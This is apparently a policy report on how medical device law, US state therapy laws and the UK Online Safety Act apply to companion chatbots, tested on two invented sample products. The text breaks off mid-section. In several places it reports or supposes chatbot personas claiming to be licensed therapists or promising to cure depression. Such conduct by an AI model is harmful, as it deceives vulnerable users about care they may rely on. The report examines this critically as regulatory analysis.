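# How the law classifies companion chatbots: health device, social network, game, consumer product or a category of their own

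## What companion chatbots are and what a legal category decides

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a person and can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many sessions. Products such as Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai are built mainly for this purpose, and their users talk to them as friends, romantic partners, mentors or confidants. Other people get something similar from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

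Until 2025, almost no law dealt specifically with companion chatbots. A lawyer advising a maker had to reason from the rules for similar categories, such as medical devices, social networks, video games and ordinary consumer products. Between August and November 2025, after several deaths that families linked to chatbots, Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules, as Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello recount in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The older categories still apply, and one product can fall into several at once, often for reasons that have little to do with how attached its users become.

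### How the products work

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next based on the human writing in its training data. Much of a companion's human-likeness comes from that writing alone. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (2027) that developers may therefore be unable to control it fully, let alone remove it. Later training tends to strengthen this human-likeness, because developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, and people who want company often rate reassurance highly.

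The company gives the model a persona, which includes a name, a manner, a backstory and often a face or a voice. It keeps the persona consistent through further training and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with the user's messages. Separate software saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input, so that the character appears to know the user. Some products also run the model on a timer while the user is away. The output may be a revised note about the user, a diary entry for the character, or an unprompted message to the user's phone.

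*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code of twelve open-source projects and compared four companion systems with four assistants. Both groups used the same mechanisms for memory, timed wake-ups and outreach. The companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, and their instructions more often gave the relationship itself as sufficient reason to contact the user. Some developers used code to enforce a user's wish to be left alone, while others only wrote it into the prompt, which the model may not follow. The study excluded commercial products because outsiders cannot inspect their code. Even so, regulators should not expect to find a clear line between companions and assistants in the architecture.

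Most dedicated companions charge a subscription. Teo and colleagues use the term "intimacy capitalism" for a company's ability to raise the price of a relationship, alter it or end it once the subscriber depends on it. Companies also measure commercial success by the time users spend. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers of Microsoft's XiaoIce, an early companion with hundreds of millions of users, optimised it for long-term engagement and counted conversation turns per session. According to *Human 2.0?*, a narrative review, people spend nearly four times as long with companions as with chatbots such as ChatGPT.

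### How many people use them

The number of users depends heavily on whether general assistants are counted along with companions. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 79% of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion, an estimated 200,000 or so children nationally. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results: 70% of all the children had used ChatGPT, and 5% had used Character.AI, the most popular companion.

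Herbert and colleagues sorted the products by how their makers marketed them, then asked the children how they used them. They found that 78% of the children had used an assistant, and half of those had used it for personal or social reasons. That is 39% of all the children, nearly five times the share who had ever opened a companion app. The personal or social uses included questions about physical health as well as talk about feelings. The children were recruited through their parents from a commercial survey panel, so some may not have reported using companion apps. The gap is still far too large to be explained by sampling.

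British adults show the same pattern. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The paper puts use of purpose-built companions at 5% and of general-purpose AI at 68%. American adults reported less emotional and social use in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), where 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

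Other surveys report much higher figures. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Different definitions of "companion" probably explain much of the gap between that figure and Australia's 8%. National habits are unlikely to explain it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Under that definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some users but not for those who only use it for tasks such as spreadsheets. Legislators must also decide whether to define companions by how people use them or by what their designers intended, and that decision can affect who faces penalties.

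### The evidence of harm and benefit

The most serious allegations concern deaths, including those of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, whose families sued. Fraser and colleagues treat such cases as warnings that show plausible ways harm could happen, but accept that the cases do not establish general causation. They cite OpenAI's figure of more than a million ChatGPT conversations about suicide every week. With that many conversations, some people will die after talking to a chatbot whether or not it contributed, and others may live because of it, which makes it hard to infer causation from individual cases.

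Research on ordinary users finds smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had somewhat lower well-being at the end, and less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The study is observational and lost nearly two-thirds of its sample. It also measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so it is unclear whether users saw people less because of the chatbot or turned to it because they already saw people less. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a US survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental-health group. NPR reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that students who turned to AI in distress had worse mental health, but the foundation's own researcher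 cautioned that the distress may have come first.

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause and effect. Kirk and colleagues built versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. Warmer versions left people about six points sadder, on a hundred-point scale, when conversations ended. These versions were eleven points more engaging at first, but only four points more by the end of the month. People grew more attached even as their enjoyment faded, and they had no discernible gain in psychological or social health. The same team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking, so part of what the trial tested is already present in ordinary assistants.

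Those assistants may harm people's social lives even when they aren't used for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI, some for a day and some for two weeks. More than four in five had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the others, and saw more people in person. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so an effect this small calls for some caution. If the effect is real, a law that covers only products with a romantic persona will miss part of the problem.

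Li and colleagues graded 58 sources and found the firmest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which deliver structured mental-health exercises and can reduce symptoms over a short period. They found emerging evidence that open-ended companions provide lasting relief from loneliness, and they warn against applying results from one kind of system to the other. Many users report feeling heard and less alone, but controlled tests have so far produced weaker evidence of benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 participants that compared daily chats with a companion to daily word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially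 assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants, and its range of estimates was wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm.

### What a category fixes

Every regime has a classification test that determines whether a law covers a product. The test may depend on the maker's claims, the links between users, or what the product can do. Companies control some of these facts more easily than others. They can quickly drop a marketing slogan, but removing a companion's memory would ruin it. A test based on marketing claims therefore encourages companies to reword them. A test based on capability is harder to escape, but it may also cover every general assistant on the market.

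The legal category also determines when the law intervenes. Medical device law can stop a product before sale, while consumer law and private lawsuits mostly operate after something has gone wrong. Neither approach suits companion chatbots well. Teo and colleagues observe that lawyers are practised at handling single harmful events with a traceable cause, but much less so at handling dependence that builds over months and varies from person to person. A short trial before launch could miss this dependence, and a court looking back years later may be unable to separate it from everything else in the user's life.

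Evidence about the effects of companion chatbots is thin, so whoever carries the burden of proof will often lose. A maker that must show safety and benefit before sale may be unable to sell its product, and an injured user who must show that the product caused the injury may lose the claim. Knox and colleagues define harm as being worse off than the person would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A claimant has to make roughly that comparison, usually from chat logs that the company holds.

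The category also determines who enforces the law and how. A health agency, an online safety regulator, a consumer authority or a data protection authority may take charge, each with its own expertise and its own view of what went wrong. Their remedies range from forced design changes to fines. In Australia, a company that breaches a direction under the codes can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Some statutes also add a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state. California's companion chatbot law does this, Fraser and colleagues note.

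Much of the political effort has gone into protecting children, and some regimes protect only them, but even that requires knowing who is a child. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Lawmakers increasingly demand age assurance, which means checking or estimating users' ages rather than just asking. Adults more often get a notice that they are talking to a machine, which is the main duty the EU's AI Act sets for chatbots. Fraser and colleagues doubt that notices do much, because users can become attached to a companion even when they know it is artificial. The adults in the British trial also knew they were talking to an AI.

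### Two sample products

This report uses two invented products to compare the regimes on the same facts. The sample app is a dedicated companion. Its persona remembers the user and sends unprompted messages, and paying customers get a romantic mode. Users can publish their own characters in a public gallery, earn points and buy gifts for the persona. The app's slogan is "feel less lonely". The sample assistant is a general assistant with memory and a warm tone. Its maker has never marketed it as a companion, though some users treat it as one.

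| What counts | Sample app | Sample assistant | Regime most concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | "Feel less lonely" | Help with many tasks | Medical device law |
| Links between users | Public gallery of user-made characters | None | Social network law |
| Play | Points, gifts, role-play | None built in | Rules for games and protections for fiction |
| Sales conduct | Paid romance, unprompted messages | No selling of intimacy | Consumer protection law |
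| Capacity for restricted content | Sexual text in romantic mode | Depends on its safeguards | Australia's online safety codes |
| Relational capability | Persona, memory, romance, outreach | Memory and warm tone | Bespoke companion chatbot statutes |

Some bodies of law apply to both products despite the differences in the table. A court hearing a product liability claim can examine the whole design of either product, and European data protection authorities will be interested in any data either one stores about its users.

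The sample app has features that are relevant to almost every regulator, while the sample assistant has far fewer. The assistant's relational capability exposes it most clearly to the new statutes, though much depends on how each statute is worded. Fraser and colleagues read California's definition as covering products like ChatGPT and find New York's unclear. The sample app's slogan may have the most serious consequences of any of its features, though it looks the most harmless. The US Surgeon General has described loneliness as a public-health priority, and a company that promises to relieve it is at least close to making a health claim.

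## Medical device law and therapy laws

Medical device law is the strictest of the older regimes because it can keep a product off the market until the maker has proved it safe and effective. But in the United States and the European Union, it applies only if the maker intends a medical use, and companion makers rarely claim one. Since 2025, several American states have created a second way to regulate chatbots by restricting which people and products may offer therapy.

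### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. Federal law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends to be used to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Software alone can qualify. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, applies this definition to mental health products. It uses the concept of mental illness in the DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, which requires a clinically significant disturbance of thinking, emotion or behaviour. The manual does not list loneliness as a disorder, so a promise to relieve loneliness is not in itself a promise to treat disease.

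The FDA starts by identifying the product's intended use, meaning the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The company's statements are the obvious evidence, but the agency can also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. If an app gave users a depression questionnaire, a diagnosis and a course of treatment, the FDA could therefore find a medical purpose even if the company disclaimed one in its terms of service.

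In practice, whether a companion chatbot is regulated as a medical device has depended mostly on how it is marketed. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, describe labelling, promotional material and overall presentation as the main trigger for FDA oversight. They argue that this rewards developers for making a product as much like therapy as they can while calling it wellness or companionship.

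Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA has a separate policy on general wellness products, revised in January 2026. It covers low-risk products whose makers claim only to support general health, for example through relaxation, stress management, sleep or self-esteem. Makers may also link healthy habits to certain chronic diseases if the link is well accepted. A claim to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. The 2026 revision dealt mainly with wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure and did little to clarify the status of conversational software.

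The guidance applies only to low-risk products, but Congress set no such limit when it excluded healthy-lifestyle software from device law. A dangerous companion could therefore fall outside device law, as long as its purpose really is unrelated to disease. This gap is serious because the worst harms alleged against companions are suicides.

Some software meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation from the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, gives one example for each of the three resulting tiers.

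| Tier | The FDA's example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress and encourage a positive outlook | No device rules |
| Enforcement discretion | An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients diagnosed with anxiety | Device rules that the FDA does not currently intend to enforce |
| Regulated device | Computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, used alongside clinician-supervised treatment | Device controls, usually with FDA review before sale |

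The first two apps might show their users almost identical text, but the second is in a higher tier because it serves people with a diagnosis. A companion that talks a user through a panic attack does much more than either app, yet it can plausibly stay in the lowest tier if its maker never mentions a disorder. Guerrieri presents the tiers as a scale of rising risk, though a companion's tier depends at least as much on its maker's claims.

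High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The maker of a lower-risk device can instead show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no such device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to classify a new type through the De Novo process. Makers must also register, maintain a quality system and report certain adverse events.

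For mental health treatments, the FDA usually expects randomised trials, because many participants improve on a placebo. The control group should use a sham product that matches the real one in everything but its therapeutic element. Such a sham seems hard to build for a companion chatbot. If users feel better because the chatbot is warm and attentive and remembers them, a sham with those qualities would contain much of the treatment, and users could easily spot a cold one.

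No generative AI product appears to have completed this process for mental health. In November 2025 the FDA counted more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices of all kinds, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI and most of which required a prescription. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Gennari and Palmieri point to one possible forerunner, a language-model tool for surgical patients that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status. That status can speed up a review, but it does not allow the tool to be sold.

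### The FDA's advisers and the 2026 discussion paper

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical patient with major depressive disorder who is tearful under growing stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that runs on a large language model and imitates conversation with a human therapist. The patient uses it alone at home. The FDA asked what evidence the members would want before the chatbot is sold, how its maker should handle thoughts of self-harm, and what the maker should monitor after sale.

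The agency then changed the scenario in stages. First, the maker sells the chatbot over the counter to people diagnosed with depression. Next, the chatbot diagnoses and treats people who have symptoms but have never seen a clinician about them. Then it covers several conditions related to sadness, and the user may just have been feeling sad. Finally, the FDA asked how the answers would change for patients aged 21 or younger.

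By the third change, the imagined user is unhappy, has no diagnosis and is talking to a machine without supervision, much like someone who might download a companion app. The remaining legal difference is that the imagined maker says the machine treats a disorder.

The committee saw potential for wider access to care, but members became more cautious as the scenario involved clinicians less. They wanted strong clinical evidence, a reliable response to suicidal users and close monitoring after release. Their advice does not bind the FDA. The meeting covered only products that already count as devices and did not settle which chatbots do.

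On 18 August 2026, FDA invited wider comment on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. In its announcement, FDA (2026) linked the project to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster. The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the first runs from non-directive information, through information that directs the user to act, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The second is the consequences of relying on an incorrect output.

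Companions fit neither axis well. Most of a companion's conversation does not direct the user to do anything, which suggests low risk, but a single reply to a suicidal user could have the most serious consequences. The second axis also rests on the assumption that harm comes from mistakes. A companion can make a user dependent without saying anything false, and a regulator that checked only for incorrect outputs would miss this. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports one idea that would help somewhat, which is to put stronger controls on functions that patients use directly, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise errors.

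The FDA's paper also does not explain which generative AI functions are devices in the first place, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also declined to address whether its ideas fit within its existing legal powers. A firm answer may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later.

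The paper drew more than 500 comments with varied advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The question of responsibility also arises between companies, since many makers build on another firm's model. The FDA would have the manufacturer evaluate the finished device, while the model's developer could volunteer information about the model. A small company that built a therapy product on another firm's model would therefore have to prove the safety of a system it did not train.

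Business groups are more worried about where the FDA draws category lines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing the risk. The Chamber opposes any presumption that patient-facing tools are riskier, and warns that abrupt category lines encourage manufacturers to design products to avoid a category rather than to address the actual risk. Companion makers already have that incentive under the intended use test, so the warning applies at least as well to the initial decision about whether a function is a device.

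### The European test

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation uses a similar idea, called intended purpose. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate disease. Regulators look for that purpose in the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, illustrate the principle with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when it holds an ice lolly and a medical device when its maker sells it for pressing down a patient's tongue.

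The EU's highest court has applied the test to more complicated products. *Brain Products* (2012) concerned a system for recording brain activity that its maker said was not for medical use. The court held that such a system is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that software that checked prescriptions against a patient's data was a medical device. Gennari and Palmieri conclude from the two cases that the manufacturer's stated purpose is decisive when a product's medical nature is in doubt. The regulation's preamble also excludes lifestyle and well-being software, similar to the American wellness exclusion.

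Once software qualifies, Rule 11 of the regulation usually determines its class. Marsfeldt and colleagues set out the classes roughly as follows.

| Class | Software it covers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Software with no medical purpose, such as a general-purpose chatbot | Nobody under device law |
| I | Medical software that no higher class covers | The manufacturer certifies it |
| IIa | Software that informs diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | An independent "notified body" reviews some documentation |
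| IIb | Software whose errors could seriously worsen a person's health, or that monitors vital signs | A notified body carries out a wider review with audits |
| III | Software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm, or that diagnoses or treats automatically without clinical oversight | A notified body carries out a comprehensive review with full audits |

A companion sold as a treatment for depression would probably fall near the top of the risk classes for medical devices. Gennari and Palmieri place software in Class III if its maker cannot exclude death as a consequence, and few makers could exclude suicide among depressed users. AI devices in Class IIa or above also automatically count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A companion sold only for company goes through none of this review, which gives makers a strong reason to avoid medical claims.

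Design can also change a product's legal status. Marsfeldt and colleagues worked through ten design questions for a chatbot that supports people recovering from strokes. Human-computer interaction researchers proposed readings of the law, and four legal scholars corrected them. Small changes in the chatbot's role, in how far its replies called for action and in whether it made contact first affected how the law treated it. A chatbot that explains what a drug does gives general information, but one that uses the patient's history to recommend a change in dose gives medical advice. The chatbot in the study had an openly medical setting, so the results apply only partly to companions. But they suggest that a companion with good memory can gradually start giving personalised medical advice even though nobody at the company has decided to offer it.

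Weak enforcement may be as much of a problem as the definition. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a study of 1,055 customised health chatbots, 59% of which acted as medical experts, some with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their names. As of September 2024, none had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators. The names and descriptions were evidence of a medical purpose, so regulators could probably have acted against many of these products under the existing test.

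### The case for judging products by what they do

Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to consider a product's actual function as well as its maker's declared purpose. A chatbot can move from small talk to something like counselling without signalling the change, whereas a friend who is a therapist can say when a chat is turning into professional help, so that both people know different rules apply. The chatbot's most important function may also emerge over months of use, long after the company has declared its purpose.

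The research institute Data & Society reaches a similar view in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, based on research on everyday use. It finds that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them, and that users' dependence on them looks very different from reliance on traditional digital health devices.

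Another version of the argument relies on existing American law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by two Harvard students, concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask about test results, but OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. The students reply that the FDA can infer intent from a product's design and from the company's knowledge of how customers behave. They argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask for diagnoses and does not build restrictions to stop them, the lack of restrictions is part of the design and so is evidence of intended use.

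This is a fair reading of how broadly the FDA can look for evidence, but the argument may be too broad, because users will ask any capable chatbot about symptoms and its developer will know that they do. If foreseeable misuse and missing restrictions always proved intent, the word "intended" would add little to the statute. The argument is strongest when other features are also evidence of medical intent, as with a product that has "Health" in its name and lets users upload medical records.

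*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, opposes regulating products such as Ash and Wysa as medical devices. It argues that they offer coping skills and a place to talk, do not claim to treat a specific condition, and would become more expensive or disappear under device rules. Registration costs $11,423 a year, before any spending on evidence, risk management and reporting. Human therapists are scarce, so people who lost a cheap chatbot might end up with no help.

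That drawback is real, but the article's evidence undercuts its distinction between wellness and treatment. The article cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms from the chatbot Therabot. A company that advertised such a result would come very close to claiming that its product treats depression, and a reader might reasonably ask to see the trial. The article also cites a ten-week study by Ash's developers in which 72% of users reported less loneliness. The study had no comparison group, so we can't separate the app's effect from the improvement some users would have had anyway.

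Reason also overstates what the FDA was considering in November 2025. The agency had limited the meeting to products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. The objection is stronger against Gennari and Palmieri, who would extend scrutiny to products whose makers claim no such purpose.

### The functional test on the sample assistant

Gennari and Palmieri offer five indicators that a product deserves health-related scrutiny: it gives tailored replies to distress, it engages in something like counselling, it adapts to the user over time, people foreseeably rely on it instead of or alongside professional care, and vulnerable people are likely to use it. They argue that a combination of these, not necessarily all five, should create a presumption that health regulation is relevant, and that the product should be assessed as a medical device where appropriate.

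The sample assistant easily meets most of the indicators, though nobody has marketed it as a companion. If a user writes that she can't stop crying since her divorce, a competent assistant will respond to her situation and suggest ways to cope, which satisfies the first indicator and probably the second. Its memory satisfies the third. It meets the fourth because many people already turn to AI for emotional support, which makes reliance foreseeable. It also meets the fifth unless its maker keeps out children and people in distress.

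The sample app also meets these indicators, so they do not separate a dedicated companion from a general assistant. Gennari and Palmieri say they do not want to treat every AI companion as a device, and they accept that intended use gives companies legal certainty. But they set no threshold for how often counselling must occur or how many users must rely on it. A maker could not know before launch whether its product would count as a device, and the product's status might change if customers started asking different questions.

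Regulators could narrow the test by requiring a structured therapeutic technique, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. That would usually exclude the sample assistant, but it might also exclude the sample app, whose main risks come from attachment, paid romance and constant availability. Regulators could instead cover only the assistant's mental health function, much as the FDA already assesses software function by function. This works for an app with a separate therapy module, but a general assistant uses the same model and text box to discuss a divorce and to help with a spreadsheet, so regulators would have no obvious component to review.

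The test could also change companies' behaviour for the worse. If warm, tailored replies to distress triggered device law, a cautious company might train its assistant to change the subject or recite a phone number. That would make some users safer, but others would lose the only thing they felt able to talk to, and nobody has good evidence on which group is larger.

### Premarket approval and recall

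In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating products based on whether they affect health, regardless of whether they offer therapy. She identifies three layers of harm: missing safeguards, designs that create dependence, and the loss of social skills, especially among children. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use, and does not displace human relationships.

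Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool because many companions are already on the market. Regulators would remove an unsafe product until the company redesigned it. She notes that most recalls in other industries are voluntary, because the threat of a compulsory recall is enough to make companies test carefully. A common safety standard would also protect a careful company from losing its users to a more addictive rival. She regards what legislators and advocates call bans on companions for minors as recalls, since the products could return once they met a safety standard.

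The brief is persuasive about incentives but less so about proof. Bernstein cites estimates that poor social connection raises the risk of premature death by 26%, but those estimates measure the danger of isolation, not whether chatbots cause it. The trials so far are short and their results mixed. To prove that its companion does not displace relationships, a company would need a long randomised study, and even a good one might not settle the question. In one trial, ChatGPT users saw more of other people after giving up AI. If a regulator took that result at face value, an ordinary assistant might also fail the displacement test.

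Bernstein says her approach does not require giving the FDA more authority, only a wider view of which software has health implications. She cites as a precedent the 2013 recognition that standalone software could be a device. That step widened the range of things that could qualify but still required a medical purpose. Her proposal would drop that requirement, so Congress would probably have to act for the FDA to run the scheme.

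Recalling a companion chatbot can also cause a kind of harm that other recalls don't, because users may experience its removal as the loss of a partner. The most dependent users, whom the recall most needs to protect, would probably take it hardest. A regulator could reduce that harm by ordering changes in stages or by requiring notice and support.

### Laws on who may offer therapy

American states license psychologists, counsellors and other therapists, and several have extended that approach to AI. Device law applies to a product based on what it is for, whereas licensing laws apply when somebody offers a service that only qualified people may provide. State authorities can apply the licensing rules without waiting for the FDA to decide what counts as a device.

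Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

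The word "improve" could apply broadly. A companion that cheers up a lonely person arguably improves that person's mental health, though its maker would reply that it offers conversation and not a therapy service. The exemption for self-help material may protect a library of breathing exercises, but it is less clear whether it protects a character that replies to the user. Until a court or the state's regulator clarifies these terms, how a maker presents its product will matter a great deal.

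Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, restricts both what AI providers say about their systems and what they offer. A provider may not state or imply that its system can deliver professional mental or behavioural health care, or that a chatbot or avatar is a therapist. It also may not offer a system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The second rule is a kind of functional test, though the word "programmed" means it still depends partly on the developer's choices.

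Utah's HB 452 permits mental health chatbots but regulates them. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those a client would have with a licensed therapist, if the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Because of this reasonable-person test, a company cannot avoid the law merely by putting a disclaimer in its terms. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is not human, faces limits on selling users' health information and may not use what users type to target advertisements. A supplier that documents its safety practices and files a suitable policy with the state gains a defence against some claims.

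Tennessee's SB 1580 (2026) is narrower. It prohibits developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. A chatbot could therefore discuss depression at length without breaching that rule, provided that no developer or deployer presented it as such a professional.

Chatbots posing as clinicians have also attracted complaints under other laws. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state authorities to investigate "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms, alleging unlicensed practice. That August, Texas's attorney general began investigating both companies over chatbots that he said presented themselves as mental health tools. Such cases are easier to prove than claims about dependence, because an investigator can ask a character whether it holds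 a licence and save the answer, without having to show that anyone became ill.

### The sample app under two slogans

With its original slogan, "feel less lonely", the sample app probably falls outside American device law, because loneliness is not a psychiatric disorder and the maker doesn't claim to cure anything. The FDA could disregard the slogan if the design suggested that the app was meant for treatment, for example if the persona screened users for depression. Memory, romance and unprompted messages don't suggest that, though they may be worrying for other reasons. The app would probably count as well-being software in the EU too.

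The state laws create more risk, mainly because of the public gallery. If a user publishes a character called "Dr Anna, licensed psychologist", the character may tell people in Nevada that it is a therapist. The company would argue that the user made that claim. A regulator could answer that the company hosts the character, supplies the model that generates its replies and earns money from the conversations. The safest course is to remove such characters and stop the model from claiming professional qualifications.

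If the maker changes the slogan to "relieves depression" but leaves the software unchanged, the app becomes a device, because depression is a disease in the FDA's sense and relieving it is treatment or mitigation. The FDA is unlikely to exercise enforcement discretion, because an open-ended chatbot for depressed people is very different from an app that offers a daily coping tip. The maker could try to show equivalence to existing computerised behavioural therapy, but the FDA's example of that category is used with a supervising clinician, so a De Novo request or full premarket approval seems more likely. Either way, the maker would need clinical evidence that it probably does not have, and selling the app before authorisation would be unlawful.

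| Law | App: "feel less lonely" | App: "relieves depression" | Sample assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably not a device | Regulated device | Not a device under the usual approach |
| EU device law | Probably well-being software | Device, plausibly Class III | General-purpose software |
| Illinois | Uncertain, because of the word "improve" | Unlawful if it amounts to offering therapy without a licensed professional | Uncertain if it gives counselling |
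| Nevada | Exposed if characters pose as therapists | Exposed because of the claim itself | Exposed if it poses as a therapist |
| Utah | Covered if users would reasonably expect therapy | Probably covered, and lawful if it meets the duties | Covered only if users would reasonably expect therapy |
| Tennessee | Exposed if it poses as a professional | The slogan alone may not be enough | Exposed if it poses as a professional |

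FDA authorisation might not solve the maker's problems in Illinois, because state law would still require a licensed professional. In Utah, the maker could sell the same app with disclosures and privacy protections, subject to federal law. A company that wanted to offer treatment honestly would therefore face a costly federal review and conflicting state rules, but it could avoid most of these obstacles by going back to the old slogan.

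Claims made by the persona itself would be harder to withdraw. Suppose the company restores "feel less lonely", but the persona tells a user, "Talking to me will cure your depression." The FDA looks at the intent of the people responsible for the product and their representatives, and it is unsettled whether a sentence that no employee wrote or approved is evidence of that intent. The company's position would be considerably weaker if it had read such messages in its logs and left the persona unchanged.

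## Social network law and one-to-one chat with a machine

Social media law gives companies duties over what their users publish to one another. Legislators wrote it with services like Facebook in mind, where strangers supply the posts and the company decides how to display, recommend and remove them. In a private chat with a companion chatbot, the company's model writes the replies and only one person reads them, so there may be no second user. A small hobby forum can therefore have legal duties that a chatbot with millions of users does not have.

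### The three tests in the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce risks to their users, especially children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. According to Woodhouse's parliamentary briefing *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act should be fully in force by mid-2027. It also applies to foreign services with links to the UK, as Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains.

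Under the Online Safety Act, the main test is whether a product is a user-to-user service, where one user can encounter content that another user made or shared. A single other user is enough. A bot can count as a user unless the provider controls it, so a company's own persona doesn't count. Some services with limited interaction between users are exempt. According to Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, these include services where users can communicate only by posting comments or reviews on the provider's own content. A companion app could therefore let customers publicly review its official characters and still be exempt.

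The second test covers services that let people search more than one website or database. A chatbot that searches the web can meet this test, and Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* describes ChatGPT as an AI search chatbot.

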